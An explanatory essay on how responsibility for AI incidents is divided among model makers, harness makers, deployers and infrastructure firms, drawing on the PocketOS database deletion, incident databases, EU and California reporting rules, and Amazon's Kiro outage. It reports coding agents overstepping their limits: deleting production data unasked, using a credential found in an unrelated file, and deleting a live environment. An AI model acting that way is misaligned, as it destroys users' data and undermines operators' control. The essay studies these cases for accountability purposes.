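# How AI incidents get attributed to the model or to the deployer

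## The parties to an AI incident and what attribution means

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to some harm, such as lost data or an injury. An attribution is a statement that the incident happened because of a particular party or component. The companies involved, journalists, editors of incident databases, insurers, regulators and judges all make attributions. They usually disagree over whether the fault lay in the AI model, in how an organisation had set it up, or in what a person told it to do. The answer tends to determine who pays and what gets fixed. The loss of a company database in April 2026 is a good first case because most of the facts are undisputed, yet people still disagreed about whose failure it was.

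### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small American company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026 it was using a coding agent, a program that takes a task in ordinary language and carries it out by editing files and running commands. The agent was Cursor, made by the US company Anysphere, and it was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account of what followed is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

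The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate version of the software where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not match what the system expected. To clear the error, it deleted a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It did this with an API token, a string of characters that serves as a key when one program sends instructions to another, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, all in nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the production database, the live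 one that customers depended on.

The deletion also seemed to erase the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume. The newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. He restored from that and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while renters were arriving to collect cars. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

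Railway recovered all the data. One of its engineers, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gave the company's account on Tuesday 28 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable on screen, and Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for all its customers. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, writes that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told ABC that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. It is unclear why they weren't in touch sooner. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and in his Saturday post he both quoted a reply from Cooper and complained that Cooper had not responded.

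Railway conceded part of the fault. Abdelwahab explained that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from Railway's dashboard, while one sent through the API took effect at once. Railway now delays both. In a statement to ABC, Cooper instead emphasized a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and called an old endpoint, an address where Railway's system accepts such requests. ABC also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. When Tom's Hardware covered the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), its reporter had seen nothing from either company about its part in the deletion.

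The two first-hand accounts conflict on whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave full access. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, including one limited to a single environment within a single project, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest type. Both may be partly right. The tokens Abdelwahab listed differ in how much of an account they reach, but none limits its holder to managing domains, which was all Crane wanted. However, a token limited to one environment was apparently available, which contradicts Crane's post.

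### Who was who

Two journalists misidentified the company behind Cursor. On 29 April, Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, described Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", and Leib's report the same day called it Railway's code editor. Both descriptions are wrong, and each attributes Cursor's part in the incident to a company that did not make Cursor.

A developer is an organisation that built the model or the AI system. PocketOS's agent had two developers, because Anthropic built the model and Anysphere built the product around it. An upstream provider is a party that supplies a component of someone else's system, as Anthropic did for Anysphere. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use under its own authority, here PocketOS. (EU law has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer".) The user is the person who operates the system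 or gives it instructions. Users often work for the deployer, as at PocketOS, but when a member of the public types into an airline's chatbot, that person is the user and the airline is the deployer.

Railway fits this vocabulary badly. It supplied the system the agent acted on and the rules under which a request from any program could destroy data, but no part of the agent itself. The AI Incident Database's public record of the case, *Incident 1469*, lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. It gives Railway neither role. Its description mentions Railway as the service through which the deletion ran and as the company that helped recover the data, and it lists Railway's API among the implicated systems. Yet Railway is the only company that publicly changed its product in the days after the deletion. The car rental firms and their customers bore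 much of the disruption, though they had no part in causing it.

### Model and harness

The model is the trained network alone, and it only produces output, mostly text. The harness is the software around the model, made up of standing instructions, tools, permissions and checks. As *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model proposes a command, a file edit or a request to another service, and the harness runs it and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step, and this repeats until the turn is over. At PocketOS, then, the model wrote the deletion request and the harness sent it.

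A harness can also require a person's approval before the agent acts. Coding agents offer settings that range from human approval of every action to none, and people tire of approving. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. Crane does not mention which setting PocketOS had chosen, which makes it much harder to divide responsibility between Anysphere and PocketOS.

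Crane does describe the written rules. Anysphere's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules were both in force. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted an instruction never to guess and another against destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Rules like these belong to the harness but have no effect unless the model follows them. A broken rule can therefore count against the model, which had the instruction and acted against it, or against whoever relied on a written instruction to prevent the action. Crane takes the second view, calling such prompts "advisory, not enforcing". Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*. Their scheme for judging whether a company can insure an AI loss gives a low score to a ban that exists only in a prompt, because the system can still do the forbidden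 thing.

Even the enforced parts of a harness can have gaps that users would not expect. *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum, concerns an agent that left its project folder and deleted a user's documents. According to the reply, Cursor's protection for outside files covers its editing tools but not commands typed into a terminal. Macs have a further barrier, but on Windows a command that the agent has permission to run can reach the whole disk. In another thread, *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a user asked whether a mass deletion was a bug or something the user had authorised. According to the reply, the command may have misfired because of how Windows handles quotation marks around a folder's name, but whether it could run without anyone seeing it first depended on the user's settings.

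Sometimes it is easy to separate the model's part in a failure from the harness's. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, found that requests to a newly released model, Claude Opus 5, failed under an older version of Claude Code before any usable answer came back. It recorded these failures as "harness incompatibilities rather than model outcomes" and excluded them from the results. The model had not done anything that could be evaluated. The PocketOS incident is harder because the model proposed an action and the harness ran it, which is also how they work together when nothing goes wrong, so "the AI deleted the database" is true only of the two together. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". That wording covers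 both model and harness, so it doesn't show which of them needs changing.

### Four questions inside one word

To call someone responsible for an incident may be to answer any of these:

1. What caused the harm?
2. Who is to blame for it?
3. Who must pay for it?
4. Who could best prevent a repeat?

People slide from one to another without noticing, and at PocketOS the answers come apart.

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened, and this incident had several. The database would have survived if the model had proposed asking for help, if the harness had held the request for approval, if the token had fewer permissions or had been kept somewhere else, or if Railway had imposed a 48-hour delay. Calling any one of these factors *the* cause requires a further reason.

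Researchers have explained the PocketOS incident differently. Ji and colleagues treat it as a case of an underspecified instruction, in which the user meant the staging environment but the instruction did not restrict the agent to it. Leung and colleagues write that the agent reportedly had orders not to touch production, and that the failure was that no technical barrier enforced them. A better instruction might have saved the data if Ji and colleagues are right, whereas Leung and colleagues' account implies that no instruction could have been relied on to do so. Crane's post does not settle the question. The rules he quotes forbid guessing and destructive git commands, and he reports no order to stay out of production.

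The experiment by Ji and colleagues gives their reading only loose support. They built 69 routine maintenance tasks, wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each, from fully explicit to vague, and ran them through five combinations of agent and model with human approval switched off. They kept the environment and tools the same so that differences in behaviour would come from the wording. Among runs in which the agents acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% hit a wrong target or went further than necessary. Vagueness about the target made these errors much more common. But signs that an action would affect a shared or production system barely made the agents less willing to act, which suggests that a sterner warning about production might not have stopped the deletion. An important difference from the incident is that each task included a request for some operation, such as removing old branches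 of code, and left details open, whereas PocketOS's agent carried out an operation that nobody had requested.

The cause of the deletion is a separate question from the cause of the lost weekend. Railway held good copies of the data throughout, and restoring them took half an hour. Most of the harm to the rental firms on Saturday therefore also depended on a misleading screen and a slow exchange between a supplier and its customer. No AI was involved in that delay.

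Blame depends on whether someone caused the harm, whether they fell short of a standard, and what they knew or should have known. Crane blamed Anysphere for advertising safeguards that did not hold, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were built into a platform that many others use. When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* records a fuller reply, in which Crane compared his suppliers to a carmaker selling airbags that do not exist, but also admitted that he had made a mistake by keeping a production key on a company computer. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Abdelwahab's post helps his case by acknowledging that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make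 the right choice obvious.

The agent's "confession", in which it listed the principles it had violated, is weak evidence about who is to blame. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The list matches what the agent did, but it does not show why the model produced the request. Crane used the confession mainly as evidence against Anysphere, and left the question of "model-level responsibility", meaning Anthropic's, to a later article.

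Contracts, insurance policies and law determine who must pay, and that can be a party nobody blames much. At first, Crane and his customers bore the losses. Crane worked through the weekend, his customers did emergency paperwork, and some newer ones were still being billed for accounts missing from the restored database. He had contacted lawyers by Saturday. For insurance, Leung and colleagues start from who operates the system, even if a vendor supplied the model. On that test the loss belongs to PocketOS, which must then show what it had allowed the agent to do, what the agent did, and that a policy it holds covers the result. If it can't show all three, it bears the loss, however badly its suppliers behaved.

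Railway was best placed to prevent a repeat, even if it deserved no blame, because it controlled the last step before the data disappeared. Its 48-hour delay took days to introduce and protects every customer from every agent, whichever model the agent uses. Abdelwahab's claim that the issue "can't happen moving forward" is fair for instant deletion through Railway's API. But agents may still search unrelated files for keys, which could lead to the same damage at another supplier, and Anthropic and Anysphere are better placed to change that. PocketOS could also keep production keys off its machines.

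### Several roles in one company

In the PocketOS incident, the model, the product, the infrastructure and the deployment each belonged to a different company, but often one company has several of these roles. Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, so it is both the model developer and the harness maker. Anysphere has its own model, Composer, and if PocketOS had chosen it, Anysphere would have been responsible for both the model and the product. Railway offers an agent that manages its customers' services from inside its dashboard. SpaceX, which has an AI arm, bought Cursor, as covered in Stratechery's *Anysphere* archive. A company that builds an agent and uses it on its own systems is developer, deployer and user at once.

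When one company holds all the roles, its teams have to settle among themselves whether to attribute an incident to the model or the deployment. One team trains the model, another writes the harness, and a third sets the permissions, so the answer determines whose work gets redone. Outsiders also lose a source of information. Because Crane and Railway were separate parties with opposed interests, they contradicted each other in public about tokens and backups, and a reader of both accounts learns things that neither contains alone. A single firm has that argument internally, and the public sees whichever version the firm decides to publish.

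## How databases and official reports name the responsible party

Few AI incidents lead to a public argument like the one between PocketOS and Railway. The lasting public record is usually a database entry that editors wrote from news stories, and researchers count those entries to estimate who causes AI harm. Companies must also report some incidents and risks to regulators. The people who fill in these records define the responsible party differently, which can change who gets named.

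### From news story to database entry

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in 2020, is modeled on the shared accident records that have helped make flying safer. It relies on published reports, mostly from the press, rather than on investigators as aviation does. Anyone can submit a report through a web form. An editor then decides whether it describes an event or only a concern, and whether the event already has an entry. Under the database's guide for editors, the title of a new entry should state the harm and may name the system, its developer or its deployer, with "allegedly" or "reportedly" where the evidence makes that necessary.

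*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and their 4,743 reports. The number of reports per incident ranged from one to dozens. A prolific submitter described ending the search for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. An attribution in the database can therefore come from a single journalist's wording, which may be wrong, as when two journalists made mistakes about the company behind Cursor.

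Each entry has separate fields for the developer and the deployer. The editors' guide that Richards and colleagues quote defines a developer as anyone responsible for producing "either the parts or the whole" of the system, and a deployer as whoever is responsible for the system once it is in real-world use. The first definition explains why the PocketOS entry lists both Anthropic and Anysphere as developers without indicating whose part failed. The second is harder to apply because an editor has to decide who was responsible for the system, which is often what the parties dispute.

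The entries have no separate field for an attacker, and editors have sometimes listed attackers under "deployer". In April 2026 hackers exploited Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. A count of deployers based on these entries will therefore include both attackers and the companies whose systems they exploited.

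In almost 45% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, one organisation was both developer and deployer. Large technology companies appear in 68% of those cases, compared with 35% of all incidents. Because these entries list the same company as developer and deployer, they don't show whether the model or its deployment was responsible. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of incidents. Four-fifths of those involved deepfakes, such as the cloned voice of a couple's son used in a phone scam.

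These shares don't describe AI incidents in general, because the entries reflect what English-language journalists find newsworthy. A few submitters, most of them current or former editors, have also supplied hundreds of reports each.

### Labels for the cause

Other schemes try to label the cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, runs an incident tracker that uses a language model to read reports in the AI Incident Database and classify each incident. Three of its labels concern causes. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* lists their possible values. The "entity" is human, AI or other, the "intent" is intentional, unintentional or other, and the "timing" is before deployment, after deployment or other.

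The entity label comes closest to naming a culprit, but it doesn't separate developers from users. The AI Incident Database defines it as the entity that a source presents as the main cause. "AI" covers the system's own decisions and actions, while "human" covers choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously and using one improperly. A developer who trained a model badly and a user who misused a good model would therefore both be labelled "human". The PocketOS incident would probably be labelled "AI", since the press mostly led with the agent, and the label would leave out the token and the missing delay.

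The timing label has a different weakness in that it records when the harm occurred, while the mistake behind it may be much older. For instance, a flaw may have entered the model in training and stayed hidden until release. Only 2% of incidents count as pre-deployment, which is unsurprising because an AI system rarely harms the public before anyone uses it.

About half of incidents are labeled "intentional", and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. These figures depend on how the language model classified the incidents. The MIT team reports that the model's labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but advises treating patterns in the data as indicative. A pilot check in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used ten incident reports, too few to establish how well the model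 handles unusual cases.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Alleged Developers*, an older page of the tracker, lists the developer as unknown in almost half of incidents. Richards and colleagues found a much lower figure, 9.4%, but they counted incidents where nobody could identify either the developer or the deployer. A large share of recorded incidents therefore can't be traced to the maker of a particular model, even when it is clear who used the system.

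Hoffmann's scheme does more to separate a model from its surroundings. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents by how the harm came about. Three mechanisms are intentional:

- Harm by design, where the developer built the system to do harm, as with apps that turn photographs of women into fake nudes.
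- Misuse, where a user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions, as when state-sponsored hackers used ChatGPT for phishing.
- Attacks on AI systems, where an outsider makes the system misbehave.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and bias. An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculated the home care due to more than 19% of the disabled people in a state programme.
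- Failures of human oversight, where people who should have caught a problem did not.
- Integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in its setting. Starbucks used software that matched shifts to expected customers, and its staff could no longer predict their hours or their pay.

The last two mechanisms let investigators say that the deployment went wrong even though the model worked as intended, or that a bad output did harm only because of what people did next. Real cases are still hard to classify. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken an English test on behalf of visa applicants in the UK. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, and they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas. Hoffmann uses this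 case to illustrate a failure of oversight, since reviewers ought to have noticed that something was wrong, but a detector that flags nearly everyone has also failed. Hoffmann allows for this by letting one incident have several mechanisms.

When Hoffmann applied the scheme to 200 randomly chosen incidents, AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 cases. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse because outsiders could not find out which model was involved. Harm by design points to the developer, while misuse points to the user. Hoffmann also assumed that harm was unintentional when nothing showed what developers or deployers had meant to happen, so a company that keeps its decisions private is more likely to get the milder label.

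### What companies add to the record

The AI Incident Database's editors know that press reports leave gaps, and they invite companies to fill them. *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* describes a response as a public, official statement from an entity allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. The statement should typically explain what happened, why, and what the company will do about it.

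Very few such statements exist. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, and by March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read the reports and concluded that 97% did not meet the definition. Only five were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators, or quoted something a company had told a journalist or regulator. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but only 163 fits the 97% figure.)

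Even the companies' official statements explain little. In 2016 a Knightscope security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre. In its report, the company emphasised that its machines had driven more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident, but said little about preventing another. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay produced racist output, the company published a blog post about learning from the episode. Richards and colleagues found that, in their official responses, the companies promised to learn but did not say what they had learned.

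Spokespeople quoted by journalists often shift blame to someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* faced accusations of running articles by invented, AI-generated authors, a spokesperson for its publisher said that the articles came from an outside supplier, which had given assurances that humans wrote them. The health-records company Epic developed an algorithm for predicting sepsis that had much higher error rates in a hospital than advertised. A spokesperson for Epic said that customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice".

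Either statement may be true and still not establish who was responsible. A hospital's ability to adjust a model doesn't show that its adjustments caused the errors, and a publisher still has to check what it prints even if a supplier has given it assurances. The database records both statements as responses, but nobody with access to the system has tested them.

Companies do not seem to explain themselves more readily when nobody else could be at fault. Incidents where one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Only 48 incidents had tagged responses, so the difference could easily change, and many of those responses were not written by companies.

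### Recoding 9,001 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues replaced the databases' own labels with new ones. They combined the AI Incident Database, a similar repository called AIAAIC, and the OECD's automated monitor, then removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. More than two-thirds came from the OECD. They used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to identify the parties from each record and the articles behind it, using definitions from the EU AI Act.

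Under the Act, a provider is a party that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and then releases it or brings it into use under its own brand. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded upstream providers separately. Under these definitions, Anysphere would be the provider in the PocketOS incident, Anthropic an upstream provider, and PocketOS the deployer. This is more informative than listing two developers side by side. Railway would still have no role, unless whoever coded the incident counted its API as part of the AI system.

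The definitions also, oddly, count a researcher who tests a product already on sale as its deployer. Stanford researchers found that speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made many more errors with Black speakers than with white ones. The coding lists the researchers as deployers, which fits the definition because they used the systems under their own authority. But a reader who took "deployer" to mean a party at fault would blame the researchers for a problem they exposed.

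To check the coding, a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. The researchers compared the two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them uses each label, then

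κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether a company deployed the system in each of 100 incidents. Each answers yes 80 times, and they agree on 90 cases. Random answers in those proportions would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. By a common convention, values above 0.6 are "substantial" and those above 0.8 are "almost perfect".

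Over three runs, kappa was 0.86–0.92 for providers and 0.66–0.84 for deployers. A kappa of 0.66 is compatible with disagreement on up to a third of cases. The gap makes sense because a product usually carries its maker's name, while deciding under whose authority someone used it takes judgement. Statistics about deployers therefore deserve less confidence than statistics about providers, even when both come from the same careful study.

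Kappa measures how consistently coders agree, and they can agree on a wrong label. Both coders were Anthropic models, which may share mistakes. Allmendinger and colleagues also compared Opus with a human coder on 100 incidents and found a kappa of 0.92, but that figure covers all the labels combined, so it doesn't show how well the model identified deployers.

Their coding scheme has one category for systems that act against users' intent in pursuit of an objective and another for systems that lack capability or robustness. The first is a form of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended. The PocketOS agent could fit either category because, to clear an error, it deleted a volume nobody had asked it to delete. The coding rules place "an agent deleting files" in the second. Coders need some such rule to agree, but it settles a disputed question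 for the sake of consistency, and a researcher who later counts cases of misalignment will find fewer because of it.

### A rule for blaming developers

Knowing who built a system does not show that its builder was at fault. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) propose attributing an incident to the developers if the system caused harm by behaving in a way that developers had designed and workers did not want.

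The researchers used a language model to find workplace incidents among 1,256 in the AI Incident Database, and could match 214 of these to specific tasks, such as gathering legal research. They then asked 202 workers and 197 developers how an AI system should behave in each task, using 12 pairs of opposed traits, such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable. They counted a mismatch with workers' preferences as a cause when a language model judged from the news reports that the system had shown the trait workers did not want, and that the incident would not have occurred if it had shown the opposite one.

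By this test, mismatched traits caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or about 84%. The researchers then checked whether the developers in their survey had preferred the unwanted trait. They report that 74% of the mismatched tasks were attributable to developers, although their counts, 293 of 378, come to 77.5%.

The rule is reasonable if someone knows what the system's developers designed, but the survey can't show that. Its 197 developers were engineers in the United States with AI expertise, and nothing in the study shows that they built the systems involved. The study uses their preferences in place of decisions that other people made, perhaps years earlier and under a manager's orders. It has better evidence about Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers, because an Amazon engineer remarked that the benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage", but the 74% isn't based on evidence of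 that kind.

The test for causation is also easy to pass. When a lawyer files a document citing cases that a chatbot invented, the incident would not have happened if the chatbot had been practical instead of imaginative. This reasoning is nearly circular, because "imaginative" here means that the chatbot invents things. The lawyer could also have prevented the incident by checking the filing. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of the mismatched tasks, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, and almost any error can count as a lack of precision. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not exclude other causes.

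Their rule has no category for the deployer. It attributes a mismatch either to developers or to "other causes", so it would never name an employer that bought a scoring tool and removed human review from its decisions. For PocketOS, the result would depend on whether developers in the survey liked AI that acts decisively. If they did and workers did not, the rule would attribute the incident to "developers", without distinguishing Anthropic from Anysphere or considering Railway's design. The survey is more useful as a warning to designers. It found that developers tend to value speed and efficiency where workers want precision and explanations, and a company could act on that without knowing who was to blame for any past incident.

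### What companies must tell regulators

Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must warn investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with these filings, but only 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents qualified, mainly because most involved no SEC-registered company. The comparison leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which appear in many incidents.

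For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company's next regular filing warned of that type of risk or whether the company had reported the incident. Companies had done at least one of these for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as damage to the information the public relies on. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

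The 67% figure is generous because even a vague warning counts as a match. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as a warning about the false answers its Bing chatbot later gave. In a sample of 94 matches, 43 relied on similarly general language. The 2% figure depends on dividing risks into 24 narrow types. When the researchers grouped these types into seven broad domains, filings covered 42% of social harms, but a warning about inaccurate chatbots then also counted as a warning about harm to public debate.

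Deployers also disclose less in securities filings. Companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, but in 24% where they only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt investors, so a filing can comply without mentioning the people harmed or explaining why the system failed.

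Incident-reporting laws deal with causes more directly. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to national authorities. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) set out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a serious incident is one where an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
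- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or even a reasonable likelihood of one. The link is to the system as a whole, so the provider doesn't have to determine whether the model or its harness was responsible before reporting. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or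 distributor and the authorities. The provider therefore leads the investigation of its own product, often relying on facts that only the deployer has.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU originally planned to apply most of its rules for those systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. With that delay, Article 73 would apply to few systems in December 2026. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

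California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of qualifying incident. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, if it results in death or injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk. The other two concern the model's behaviour. One is a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the other is deception of the developer that subverts its controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception must be reported even if it harms no one, but only once the developer concludes that its own model was deceptive.

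California's SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not require the form to include a cause. Deployers have no duty to report, though members of the public may. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of an incident.

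The loss of PocketOS's data would probably have triggered neither regime. Nobody was injured, and a general coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk in the EU. Even where a law applies, a report may not reliably identify the cause. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They concluded that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from reporting. A provider that reports under Article 73 is explaining its own product's failure to an authority that can take action against it, and the Act does not require the provider to tell the public.

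## Where company postmortems end the chain of causes

Some companies publicly explain their AI failures even when no law requires it, usually in a postmortem, a written account of what went wrong and what will change. The company has to decide how far back to trace the causes, and that decision largely determines who gets named.

### From timeline to root cause

*Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, writes postmortems. The team builds a timeline that starts with the event that triggered the problem, such as a faulty software release, and must explain any gap of more than 10 to 15 minutes. They then measure the harm to customers and ask how they could have detected, diagnosed and fixed the problem faster. To find the cause, they use the "five whys", asking why the problem occurred, then why that answer was true,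 and so on. The root cause is the answer at which they stop, and the earlier answers are contributing factors. The postmortem ends with a list of actions, typically six to eight at Amazon, each with an owner and a due date.

AWS illustrates the five whys with an example in which a typo led to an action that caused a problem. Nothing caught the typo because the team's process did not include a check, and the process lacked one because the program in which staff typed their commands had no such feature. An investigator can get the facts right and still name either the person who made the typo or whoever built or chose the program, depending on which answer they stop at.

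AWS tells investigators to stop when they are confident that they have found the root causes, which leaves the choice to their judgement. But when they find human error, they should always ask why it was possible. In *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, AWS lists it as bad practice to identify only human errors and do nothing to prevent them. Dekker, in a field guide for accident investigators, similarly writes that human error can be the conclusion of an investigation or its starting point.

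An incident can also have several causes, but a chain of whys follows only one at a time. PocketOS lost its database because an agent sent a deletion request and because Railway carried it out immediately. An investigator who pursues either answer may never return to the other. Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025), a blog post about AWS's method, adds that working software is full of defects, most of which never cause an outage. A defect alone therefore can't explain an outage, so investigators also need to know what interacted with it.

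### "User error" in the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025 an AWS service was disrupted for 13 hours. On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI tool was responsible. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro had determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

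Amazon published a reply the next day, saying that the disruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It attributed the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It blamed a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program can use, and said the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling AI's involvement a "coincidence".

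Amazon is right about the role. Permissions that let Kiro delete an environment would also have let an engineer or an ordinary script delete it, and narrower permissions would have stopped all three. The Financial Times's account can also be true. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

But the role only explains why a deletion was possible. A script deletes an environment because someone wrote that step into it, and investigators can ask an engineer why they deleted one by hand. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro itself decided to delete the environment. To justify the word "coincidence", Amazon would have to show that an engineer or a script doing the same job with the same role would have been about as likely to delete it, but it offered no such comparison.

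Neither account explains why Kiro took a destructive step. Perhaps the harness gave it no sign that the environment was live, or the engineer's instruction was vague, or the model tends to start over rather than make a careful repair. A different team would have to fix each of these. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, signs of a production system barely made agents less willing to act. That is a reason to take the last possibility seriously, though it can't show what happened at Amazon.

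Other agents have done similar damage, as in the PocketOS case and in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a user's database. These cases make "coincidence" a less persuasive explanation, but agents now do so much programming that they will be in use during many outages they did not cause.

Amazon also did not make clear what the user did wrong. It told the Financial Times that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". Approval is a separate control, so broad permissions don't explain why nobody stopped the deletion. The engineer may have switched approval off or approved the deletion without reading the request closely. "User error" is a fair description if the engineer knowingly agreed to delete a live system, but if the whole team ran Kiro with approval switched off, the error was not just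 one user's.

Amazon says it added safeguards after the outage, including mandatory peer review for production access, so it evidently looked internally at why the error was possible, as its own guide requires. Its public statement still blamed the user first. Amazon sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to prefer that explanation, though the explanation could still be correct.

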